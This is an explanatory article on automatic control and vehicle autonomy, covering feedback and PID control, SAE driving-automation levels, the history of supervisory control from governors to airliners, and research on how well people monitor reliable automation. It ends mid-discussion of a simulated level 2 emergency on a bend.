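# From human supervision to full autonomy: automatic control and the self-driving car

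## How does automatic control differ from autonomy?

Automatic control is the branch of engineering in which machines hold a physical quantity, such as a speed, a temperature or a ship's course, close to a wanted value without constant human adjustment. Examples include steam-engine governors, thermostats, aircraft autopilots and cruise control. For most of the field's history, people still chose the value, planned the work it served and dealt with whatever went wrong. Developers of self-driving cars set out to automate those tasks too, on open roads among other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. This larger ambition is usually called autonomy, though engineers disagree about what the term covers.

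### The feedback loop

Someone adjusting a shower feels the water, compares it with the temperature they want and turns the tap, then does the same again once the pipes have warmed up. The American Automatic Control Council's *What is Automatic Control?* uses this example and defines automatic control as the same cycle of measurement, comparison and adjustment carried out by machines. Engineers call the desired value the set point and the cycle a feedback loop, because the effect of each adjustment shows up in the next measurement.

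Cruise control is a feedback loop that many drivers have used. It went on sale in 1958 as an option on the Chrysler Imperial, and as Caltech's *Cruise control* describes it, the device senses the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and accelerates or slows the car accordingly. The University of Alberta's *Example*, a classroom exercise, reduces the car to a mass of 1,000 kilograms with an engine force u pushing it forward and a drag bv holding it back. Here v is the speed in metres per second and b is 50 newtons for each metre per second. Newton's law then gives

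mass × acceleration = u − bv.

The simplest controller makes the force proportional to the gap between the set point r and the measured speed:

u = K(r − v).

The constant K, the gain, fixes how much force each metre per second of shortfall produces. Once the car has settled, its acceleration is zero, so K(r − v) = bv, and the steady speed is

v = Kr / (K + b).

With r = 30 metres per second, K = 950 and b = 50, the car settles at 28.5 metres per second, which is 1.5 too slow even though nothing is broken. Drag at that speed is 1,425 newtons, and this kind of controller produces force only while there is a gap between the desired and actual speeds. A gap of 1.5 metres per second produces exactly the force needed to balance the drag (950 × 1.5 = 1,425). A larger K shrinks the gap but never closes it. The standard solution is to add a term that accumulates the error over time, so that the force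 keeps growing while the car is too slow. Åström and Kumar (2014), in *Control*, trace this "integral action" to a governor that the Périer brothers designed in about 1790.

The loop helps the car hold its speed on a hill. On a slope of four degrees, gravity pulls the model car back with roughly 680 newtons. If the driver kept the engine force fixed at 1,425 newtons, the speed would drop from 28.5 to below 15 metres per second. With the loop running, it drops to about 27.8. The controller needs no map or slope sensor because it responds only to the fall in speed that the hill causes. It handles a heavy load the same way. In Caltech's simulation, which includes the integral term, cars whose masses differed by a factor of three all reached the desired speed within about five seconds.

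The formula also leaves out everything else about the drive, including whether 30 metres per second is legal, the road is wet, a lorry has stopped ahead or the driver meant to take the last exit. If the speed sensor is wrong, the loop will steadily hold the wrong speed. The target speed, r, also has to be set from outside the loop.

### Regulation, supervision and planning

The set point r is determined by a layer of work above the control loop. The loop itself handles regulation, which here means holding the speed. Supervision means choosing and changing set points and watching for faults. Planning means choosing the goal and the route, and working out what sort of situation the car is in.

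The same distinction applies outside cars. In *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, the control engineer Panos Antsaklis (2020) gives the example of a steel mill, where regulators hold the rollers at set speeds that are chosen according to current orders, maintenance schedules and which machines are free. The supervisor can also be a computer. In *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, the engineer Alessandro Pinto (2023) describes large buildings where a supervisory controller picks set points for the chillers based on occupancy and the time of day, and local controllers track the temperature of each zone. Engineers call both cases supervisory control, in which a person or a computer gives goals or set points to automatic loops, monitors them and steps in when needed. But the building's supervisor follows a policy, and the person who wrote that policy beforehand did the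 planning.

Antsaklis's own early work was on moving the top layer into the machine. His design for an autonomous spacecraft has three levels. The execution level at the bottom runs conventional control algorithms, the management level at the top only makes decisions, and the coordination level between them does some of both. He describes the aim as, in a way, bringing Houston's mission control on board.

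A human driver works in all three layers at once, mostly without noticing. The small corrections that keep the car in its lane are regulation. Slowing down in heavy rain and noticing that the brakes pull to the left are both supervision. Planning includes choosing the destination and the route, and also understanding that the police officer at the junction wants traffic to go through the red light. A driver who switches on cruise control hands over one regulation task and keeps everything else.

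The car industry divides the work a little differently. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary, separates operational effort (split-second steering and braking), tactical effort (overtaking, changing lanes, selecting a speed) and strategic effort (whether, when and where to go). The two divisions do not match exactly, since overtaking involves both changing set points and judging what other drivers are doing. SAE International counts operational and tactical effort as the driving task and leaves strategy out, so even a car that drives itself everywhere need not choose where to go.

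### Where autonomy begins

Pinto distinguishes a traditional controlled system from an autonomous one by how much the designers could specify in advance. In a controlled system, the environment stays within specified limits on physical variables. People operate the system through a finite set of well-defined commands, typically switches and numerical set points, and read its state on a display. A person with a broader goal, such as getting to the coast by noon, must first break it down into those commands. These restrictions give the designers accurate models and known error bounds. They also need predictions only over short times, so a cruise controller, for example, has little need to predict the next ten minutes.

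An autonomous system replaces the human operator, and its designers lose most of these simplifications. They can't fully specify the environment or list every possible goal. Sensor readings are also harder to interpret. A speed sensor directly measures the quantity the controller needs, whereas a camera produces a grid of pixel values, and the software has to determine whether they show a child or a postbox. Nobody has an equation for that, so engineers use models trained on data. Plans also extend further into the future than control laws do, so the predictions behind them are less accurate. Success is harder to define too. Cruise control succeeds if it keeps the speed error small, but a planner is judged by its score on a cost function in which people have tried to express their preferences, including about what is safe or ethical.

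Pinto treats both automatic and autonomous machines as cyber-physical systems, in which computers and networks sense and control physical processes. Åström and Kumar write that by around 2000, networks, sensors, powerful computers and complex software had become so widespread that control engineering needed tight integration with computer science and communications. Research programmes followed in Europe and the United States, and the term dates from those years, when the American programme was called Cyber-Physical Systems. Pinto points out that autonomy does not depend on networking, since an autonomous machine can stand alone in one place or be distributed across a network.

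Pinto describes two ends of a range, and many machines lie between them. Adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car in front, responds to a small part of the traffic and still takes only a few commands. Antsaklis's definition is more useful for such cases because it makes autonomy a matter of degree. It calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if the system can reach all the goals, despite all the uncertainties, without outside help. Whether a machine is autonomous therefore depends on which goals and uncertainties are specified. Ordinary cruise control is autonomous for holding a speed on moderate slopes, but not for holding a speed on a very steep road or for getting to town.

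The uncertainties are an essential part of the definition. Antsaklis argues that with perfect knowledge of a machine and its surroundings, engineers could program every movement beforehand and the machine would need no sensing. He compares an airport train with a city car. Both carry passengers from one place to another, but the car is a far harder engineering problem because it faces more uncertainty. The train runs on fixed rails, with reasonable guarantees that nobody will cross them, and the remaining uncertainty is mainly in how passengers move in and out at the stations. The car, even if it never leaves its lane, meets traffic lights, other cars that cut in without warning, pedestrians who step out, and weather that affects both its sensors and its braking distance.

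Antsaklis expresses the definition as a formula, level of autonomy = (measure of the goals) × (measure of the uncertainties), and offers a second version that divides the goals by the amount of intervention the system needs. A home thermostat illustrates the second version. A simple thermostat keeps a house comfortable and energy-efficient only if the residents change the set point as they come, go and sleep. A smart thermostat with occupancy sensors reaches the same goal with less intervention, so it scores higher. The formulas work well for ranking systems but are hard to use for calculation, since there is no common unit for uncertainties as different as road gradients and pedestrians. Antsaklis also concedes that comparison gets more complex when the goals differ too.

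Antsaklis also holds that every autonomous system is a control system, because it has goals and some mechanism for reaching them under uncertainty, and such a mechanism is a control system. He says he uses "control" in something close to its everyday sense, to cover any decision mechanism that typically works from sensor measurements and feedback and acts through actuators. Someone who kept the word for loops like u = K(r − v) could deny that a route planner controls anything, so the claim is partly true by definition. It also has some factual content, because a vehicle following a route does measure its position, compare it with the plan and correct. Any plan must also end up as set points for the loops that move the steering and the throttle, so autonomy adds layers on top of regulation without removing any of it.

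Antsaklis's definition of autonomy requires a set of uncertainties, but Pinto points out that nobody can list them for an open road. This makes it hard to establish that a car is autonomous there, and the same problem arises in testing.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" for cars. Its committee notes that people apply the word to anything from partial to full automation, and that a vehicle that relies on outside communication for important functions is better described as cooperative. Even the most advanced systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands, so they are not self-governing. SAE classifies features by how they divide roles between person and machine. Such scales are older than the self-driving car. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up one with ten levels in 1978, but the car industry uses SAE's,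 which runs from 0 to 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who monitors the road | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, person the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request |
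| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System |

The fallback is what happens when the automation fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. At levels 1 and 2, broadly called driver assistance, a human driver must supervise at all times. Adaptive cruise control is level 1, but plain cruise control is level 0 because it does not respond to events outside the car. From level 3 upwards, the hardware and software perform the whole driving task, and SAE International calls them an automated driving system. At level 3, nobody has to watch the road, but a person must be ready to resume driving when the vehicle issues a takeover request. The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At level 4, if the system cannot continue the trip, it must reach a minimal risk condition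 without human help. This is a stable stopped state, such as being parked on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

Levels 4 and 5, which have the same entries in the table, differ in their operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only within a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A Level 5 system has no such limits and must be able to drive on any road that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage.

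A level therefore means little without its domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, and SAE International observes that a level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces a much higher technical bar. Antsaklis's comparison of the train and the car makes the same point, with his uncertainties corresponding to the domain and the level recording who has to intervene. He overlooks this when he scores the SAE scale. He gives every level the same goals and raises the uncertainties in even steps, which produces 60 for level 3 and 80 for level 4. The airport shuttle therefore scores higher than the car in the rain, though by his own definition it should not. SAE treats the numbers as names for different divisions of labour, not as a ranking.

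For the same reason, SAE International rules out fractional or qualified levels such as 2.5. The press still uses them, as when Thairath Online's *Update on SAE Levels* (2026) presents "Level 2++", in which drivers take their hands off the wheel but keep their eyes on the road, as a new standard for expensive cars. The taxonomy itself may change. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and had marked it for revision by October 2025.

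Levels also describe what the manufacturer intends, which no test can measure. A prototype intended for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a safety driver, a trained employee ready to take over, sits at the wheel and monitors it. In SAE's terms, someone who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a level 3 car is still its fallback, the person expected to take over when needed.

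## How did engineers automate control while keeping people as supervisors?

People and machines shared the work of control long before SAE International defined numbered levels of driving automation. From the steam engine to the airliner, engineers automated more of the person's share, one layer at a time.

### The governor and the first autopilots

Early steam engines sped up whenever their load fell, and someone had to correct the speed by adjusting the steam valve by hand. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, traces the automatic remedy to the late 1780s, when James Watt's partner Matthew Boulton visited the Albion Mill in London. There he saw a spinning pendulum that sensed the speed of the millstones and controlled the force pressing them together. Boulton and Watt put a similar device, called a governor, on their engine. Its two heavy balls swing outwards as the engine speeds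 up, moving a linkage that partly closes the steam valve.

The governor only took over adjusting one valve. Workers still fed the boiler, started and stopped the engine, and decided how fast it should run. Early governors didn't control speed very well either. Like the simple cruise controller, they left a permanent gap between the desired and actual speeds, so engineers of the time said they could "moderate" but not "regulate". They also reacted slowly to changes in load, and friction in the mechanism could make the speed swing up and down indefinitely. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which a governed engine settles at a steady speed. Edward Routh and Adolf Hurwitz later independently found a test that covers more complicated systems.

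To control ships and aircraft automatically, engineers needed a way to sense direction as well as speed. The American inventor Elmer Sperry used the gyroscope, a fast-spinning wheel that keeps its orientation when its mount tilts. With his son Lawrence he built an aircraft stabiliser, which drew acclaim at a demonstration in Paris in 1914. Four gyroscopes formed a level reference platform. Electrical, mechanical and pneumatic parts detected how far the aircraft had tilted from the platform and moved the control surfaces to level it. The device also adjusted the strength of its corrections to the airspeed. Bissell notes that Sperry designed it by intuition, without using any theory.

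This first autopilot kept the aircraft level by controlling pitch and roll. The pilot still had to navigate, watch the weather and land. By the mid-1930s some airlines were using Sperry autopilots on long flights, where hours of small corrections had been the tiring part of the job.

### Steering as a formula

Helmsmen already knew what good steering involved. As a ship swings back towards her course, a good helmsman eases the rudder and then "meets" her with a little opposite rudder, so that she doesn't swing past. In a steady crosswind he also holds some rudder on all the time. Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian naval officer who had emigrated to the United States, set out in 1922 to turn this skill into mathematics. He had earlier measured how well the human eye detects slow turning, in order to compare it with an instrument of his own. Bennett (1984), in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering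 of Ships*, reconstructs the analysis that followed, and its most useful result is what engineers now call three-term or PID control:

rudder angle = P × e + I × ∫e dt + D × (de/dt).

Here e is the heading error in degrees, and P, I and D are constants that the designer chooses.

The first term is proportional to the present error. With P = 1.5, a ship 4 degrees off course gets 6 degrees of rudder. If this term is used alone, a heavy ship swings past its course because it is still turning when it gets there. The term also leaves the same kind of gap as the simple cruise controller. If a steady wind takes 3 degrees of rudder to resist, the ship settles 2 degrees off course.

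The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing, and it reproduces the helmsman's "meeting". Suppose the ship is 4 degrees off course but already swinging back at half a degree per second, and D is 15 seconds. The proportional term contributes 6 degrees of rudder and the derivative term minus 7.5, so the rudder is 1.5 degrees in the opposite direction before the ship reaches its course.

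The integral term closes that gap, as it does in cruise control. Once the ship is steady on course, this term supplies the 3 degrees needed to counter the wind.

Minorsky showed this with an equation for the turning ship:

A × (angular acceleration) + B × (rate of turn) + k × (rudder angle) = W.

A is the ship's inertia, B the resistance to turning, k the effectiveness of the rudder and W the turning force of the wind. Putting the three-term formula in for the rudder angle and differentiating once leaves only the rate of change of W on the right-hand side. For a steady wind that is zero, so the wind has no lasting effect on the heading. Minorsky called the result remarkable. He then applied Hurwitz's test and found that, with the constants all positive, the ship settles only if

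(B + kD) × P > A × I.

Too much integral action therefore makes the ship weave in growing swings. The limit is lower for heavier ships, though more derivative action raises it. The same analysis explained why steering by the proportional term alone had worked tolerably on small vessels but failed on large ones. As ships get bigger, their inertia grows faster than the resistance that damps their swings.

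Minorsky also stressed that no such controller anticipates a disturbance. It responds only after the ship has started to turn, whereas a helmsman who sees a squall approaching can act before it arrives.

Minorsky's sea trials, on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923, used a version without the integral term. At first the ship wandered about 2 degrees to either side of her course. After he added a term for angular acceleration, the rudder needed to move no more than 2 or 3 degrees, too little for the indicator on the bridge to register. The US Navy removed the equipment anyway because, as one of its captains explained, the crews at sea were strenuously opposed to automatic steering. Merchant shipping was more receptive, and Sperry's company sold its own system widely, although one of its directors called part of the method "an unscientific dodge". On those ships the machine did the helmsman's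 work, while an officer still set the course.

### Computers above the loops

Factories adopted three-term (PID) control in the 1930s. By 1950 the major instrument companies all sold PID controllers that ran on compressed air. Each controller held one temperature, pressure or flow at a set point that a person had chosen. A computer in such a plant could either choose the set points or replace the controllers.

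In March 1959 Texaco put a computer on line at its plant in Port Arthur, Texas, in a unit that joined small hydrocarbon molecules into larger ones. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) calls it the first industrial control system built on a digital computer. The computer took in 103 measurements. Nine of its 14 control outputs adjusted the set points of ordinary analogue controllers, and the other five worked the reactor's feed valves directly. The supplier, Ramo-Wooldridge, had come from the American ballistic missile programme and was looking for civilian customers.

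Engineers had good reason to leave the old controllers in place, because early computers broke down often. The insurer Metropolitan Life reported that its machine was available 81 per cent of the time, which was considered very high for the early 1950s. If a computer that only adjusts set points stops, the controllers below it can keep holding the last values they received.

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) chose the second way at its soda ash plant in Fleetwood, Lancashire. From November 1962, a Ferranti computer read 224 measurements and ran 98 control loops directly, with no analogue controllers in between. Engineers programmed it by pushing pegs into a board, one for each bit of memory. The computer ran for three years. The chemical company Monsanto, prompted by news of the project, had run a similar trial in Texas for three months earlier in 1962. Computer control was attractive because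 each analogue loop needed its own controller, whereas a computer could take on another loop for little extra money. But the plant then depended on one machine, unless it kept spare controllers.

The two designs differed less in their effect on operators than in their engineering. At Fleetwood the computer took over regulation, which operators had long since handed to analogue controllers. The Port Arthur computer took over more of the operators' own work, because choosing set points had been part of their job. In many other early installations, the computer only calculated how well the plant was running and recommended settings, and operators decided whether to use them. By 1965 industry had more than 1,000 computers in some form of control application.

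### What the supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the operator's new job its standard description. In 1983 he chaired a workshop on it for the US National Research Council. The resulting report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), compares the operator to a manager with staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's part. Strictly, the term applies only where the computer closes a control loop itself, so that it can respond to new measurements without the operator's intervention.

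Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions, which also describe a shift in an automated plant fairly well. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when to shut the process down. Instructing means programming those decisions into the computer. Monitoring, which fills most of a normal shift, means watching the process run and occasionally adjusting a set point. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to stop a task, deal with an emergency or make a repair, after working out what has gone wrong. Learning means using this experience to plan better next time.

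The supervisor's functions operate on different timescales. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other quickly, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and what operators learn may change their plans only much later. The work is therefore intermittent and requires thinking more than manual skill. One supervisor's computer can also direct many lower-level controllers at once, so nobody can follow everything. Operators depend on summaries and alarms, and have to stay ready through long periods when nothing needs doing, which people find hard.

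Sheridan and Hennessy reported the prevailing belief that people were far better than any computer at running a complex process in unusual circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the equations or criteria for those circumstances. Engineers automated the cases they could define beforehand, including some of the most dangerous, and left the rest to people. In nuclear power stations, for example, electronic systems responded to an extreme emergency by inserting the boron rods and injecting coolant without waiting for anyone. The operators took the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures entirely themselves.

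### Undersea robots and the ten levels

Sheridan had reached a similar position earlier. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied undersea vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Divers were reaching their limits of depth and skill, and they were dying at an alarming rate in the North Sea. A fully autonomous robot would have been an appealing replacement, but Sheridan and Verplank observed that nobody had one or understood how to build one. Fixed automation suits undersea jobs that are always the same, but many are different every time. Failures at depth are also expensive, which favours cautious design.

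They therefore recommended adding modest computer help to remotely operated vehicles and keeping people for at least the higher-level planning, decisions and control. They were judging the technology of the 1970s, and expected computers to take over some human functions in time and so increase the demands of the functions left to people.

An experimental system called SUPERMAN put the recommendation into practice. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes how the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the machine as it did the well-defined parts. To remove a nut from a bolt, for example, the operator guided the arm to the nut, wherever it was, and pressed a button. The computer then gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the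 thread, so the computer let go, returned the arm to its starting position and turned the nut again. Control went back to the operator once the nut came free, but the operator could also take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

The 1978 report is now best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. Later authors usually reprint the scale in the shortened form below.

| Level | What the computer does |
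|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to |
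| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The scale showed many arrangements between manual and automatic control, at a time when engineers tended to think of a system as one or the other. The original version also showed the human's part in each step beside the computer's, with arrows between them. The short version keeps only the computer's part, which makes the scale easier to read as a ladder where the human role disappears towards the top.

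The main objection to the scale is that a single number hides which function the machine performs. An autopilot that holds the altitude a pilot selects only acts, while a computer that works out the best route for a pilot to fly by hand only decides. Putting both on one scale, at any level, loses the difference that matters most to the pilot. Some critics add that the scale wrongly makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Sperry's stabiliser, for example, took over a good deal of work without reducing the pilot's authority. Others complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to pick, though Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to.

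In 2000 Sheridan himself helped to revise the scale, working with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. They divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can be automated to a different degree, so a system has a profile instead of a single level. The altitude-holding autopilot, for example, rates high on action and low on decision. To choose among profiles, they proposed that designers ask first how the automation will affect the performance of the people who work with it, and then how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Separating the functions answers the objection that a single level hides them, but designers must now predict human behaviour, which is much harder than assigning a level to each function.

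### The airliner

The airliner is the most developed case of supervisory control in everyday use. In the 1950s, according to *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a Forbes BiH article on single-pilot airliners, the cockpit held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Two pilots now do all their work with the help of several layers of automation.

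The autopilot is the lowest level of control and holds a heading, a height and a speed. The flight management computer sits above it, much as the Port Arthur computer sat above its analogue controllers. It stores the route the crew entered, calculates the heights and speeds along it, and sends them to the autopilot as set points. Near the ground, an automatic landing system can follow radio beams from the runway to touchdown, which is most useful in fog. The crew decide whether to use this system. They also lower the flaps and wheels, watch the approach, and abandon the landing if something looks wrong.

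Pilots also remain in charge of planning. They check the route before departure and change it if there is a storm, a closed airport or a sick passenger, and the captain is responsible for the flight whatever the automation does. Specialists have long argued over whether it is wise to make pilots "flight managers" who supervise machines. SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, treats this as a question of how much automation to use and when, since pilots can switch between levels of automation during a flight.

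Manufacturers have since proposed removing one of the two remaining pilots, at least for part of the flight. According to Forbes BiH, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, in 2017 to examine whether airliners could fly with a single pilot. A more modest version, extended minimum-crew operations, would leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other slept. In commercial air transport, European rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every jet and of any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

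The manufacturers argued that existing automation already handles long stretches of cruise. EASA commissioned a study of whether one pilot would be as safe as two, which included tests in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (June 2025) reported the study's conclusion that equal safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with today's cockpits. EASA listed five main concerns: detecting that the lone pilot has become incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks, and toilet breaks. These concern the second pilot's other job of supervising the first, rather than the autopilot's ability to hold a course.

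The agency has moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. Pilots' unions claim some of the credit. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, an article for the largest of these unions, quotes its president as saying that talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 had stalled. The proposals have not been dropped, though. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign against them on 6 December 2026, and still describes them as a threat in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Both organisations want to protect jobs as well as passengers, but the regulator's own study supports them on the central question of safety.

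In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) attributes the decision to widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions and an accident rate about twice that of comparable Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a second pilot adds to safety.

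In Europe, EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces pilots' workload and monitors their alertness. Airlines would use it first with two pilots on board, and the agency will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show that the technology makes flying safer.

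## Why do people supervise reliable automation badly?

People find it hard to watch a machine that hardly ever fails, and two of EASA's worries about a lone pilot, drowsiness and grogginess after waking, are part of this wider problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem for chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that automating the easy parts of an operator's job can make the difficult parts harder, so a more advanced control system may depend more heavily on its operator.

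### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates every task that anyone can specify and leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of remaining tasks. Sheridan and Hennessy reported the same division of work. This step is reasoning, and it needs little evidence because it describes how designers work. Bainbridge also held that designers' own errors cause many operating problems, but she admitted that the evidence for this was thin because people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them.

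Studies from the early 1970s had compared how experienced operators and beginners moved a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the process settled smoothly. With beginners, it swung around the target, much as Minorsky's ship did when the rudder responded only to the present error. Bainbridge added that physical skills fade without use, especially the timing and size of corrections, though she cited no study for this. She inferred that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. That person takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

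Knowledge also suffers from disuse, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

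The claim that people monitor poorly has the most experimental support. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

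Bainbridge's last step is purely logical. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot repeat the calculation in time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this an impossible task. That seems right for a computer balancing dozens of flows in a refinery, but it is too strong for driving. A passenger who could not steer a car through traffic can still see that it is heading for a wall. Someone supervising a car will find it harder to be looking at the right moment than to recognize the danger.

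Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If operators have minutes to respond, they can work out what is happening, provided they practise by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, however. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Some driving failures develop this quickly, since a car at motorway speed can leave its lane in a second or two.

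Experiments support much of this. Barry Strauch's 2017 tribute, *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, describes work by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automatic one. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), considers the ironies still unresolved. Bainbridge, however, also cited experiments in which people did better by hand with a single control loop but better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. Automation helps people who are overloaded, but a driver on an empty motorway has too little to do.

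### How attention fades

The half-hour limit goes back to the Second World War. British aircrew searched for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, and they missed more and more signals as the hours passed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory version of the job that he built. A pointer moved around a plain white background in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and occasionally made a double jump. Volunteers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps.

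The accuracy of Mackworth's observers fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later studies found that at least half of the eventual loss occurred in the first 15 minutes. Bainbridge's word "impossible" therefore overstates the result, because the observers went on detecting signals. A moderate decline still matters in a car, because a driver who misses a single stationary lorry could crash into it.

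Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth also tested remedies, and that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, which suggests that warnings in an owner's manual may not keep drivers attentive.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing something. One is sensitivity, written d′:

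d′ = (average impression made by a signal − average impression made by background) / spread of the impressions.

Observers may report fewer signals because d′ has fallen, which means signals and background have become harder to tell apart. They may also have raised their criterion, which is how strong an impression must be before they report it. Observers who learn that signals are rare may sensibly demand stronger evidence, so they report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms. Many experiments fit this second explanation. Klein and Feltmate add that some observers may stop attending for a while, which looks much the same in the data.

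A driver who has learned that the car nearly always brakes by itself may wait for more evidence before stepping in, which leaves less distance to stop. Failures on the road are also far rarer than signals in the laboratory. Klein and Feltmate reproduce typical experiments with about 30 signals an hour, whereas McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, cite an analysis of one partly automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

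Besides getting tired, people shift their attention away from machines they trust. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the classic experiment, by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. Volunteers with no pilot training worked on a simulated flight task. When they watched the engine readings themselves, they detected more than 70 per cent of failures. When automation watched the engines while they steered and managed the fuel, they caught far fewer of the automation's failures. The drop disappeared when monitoring the automation was their only job. On this evidence, people can supervise a machine reasonably well for a time if they have nothing else to do, but drivers usually have a phone within reach that can distract them.

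### From the laboratory to the road

Road studies show that drivers look at the road less once the car steers itself. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) cites one in which drivers looked at the road 76 per cent of the time when driving by hand and 64 per cent with the automation on. The paper's own experiment tested whether drivers take in what they look at instead. Twenty-seven people drove a simulator past roadside billboards showing company logos, for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, then took a surprise memory test. They were more likely to look at the billboards they passed with the automation on, and to recognise them afterwards. Nobody had to take over in an emergency, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shift in attention would affect a driver's ability to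 do so.

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, did stage an emergency, based on what a Volkswagen and a Tesla had done in road tests. Thirty-two people drove a simulated car with level 2 automation along a country road. After 8.7 kilometres without a fault, they reached a bend with a radius of 190 metres. A car going round a bend needs a sideways acceleration of

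a = v² / r,

where v is its speed and r is the radius. European rules limit this kind of steering system to 3 metres per second squared. On that bend the limit corresponds to √(3 × 190), or about 24 metres per second (86 kilometres an hour). Any faster, and the car runs wide, in this case towards oncoming traffic.

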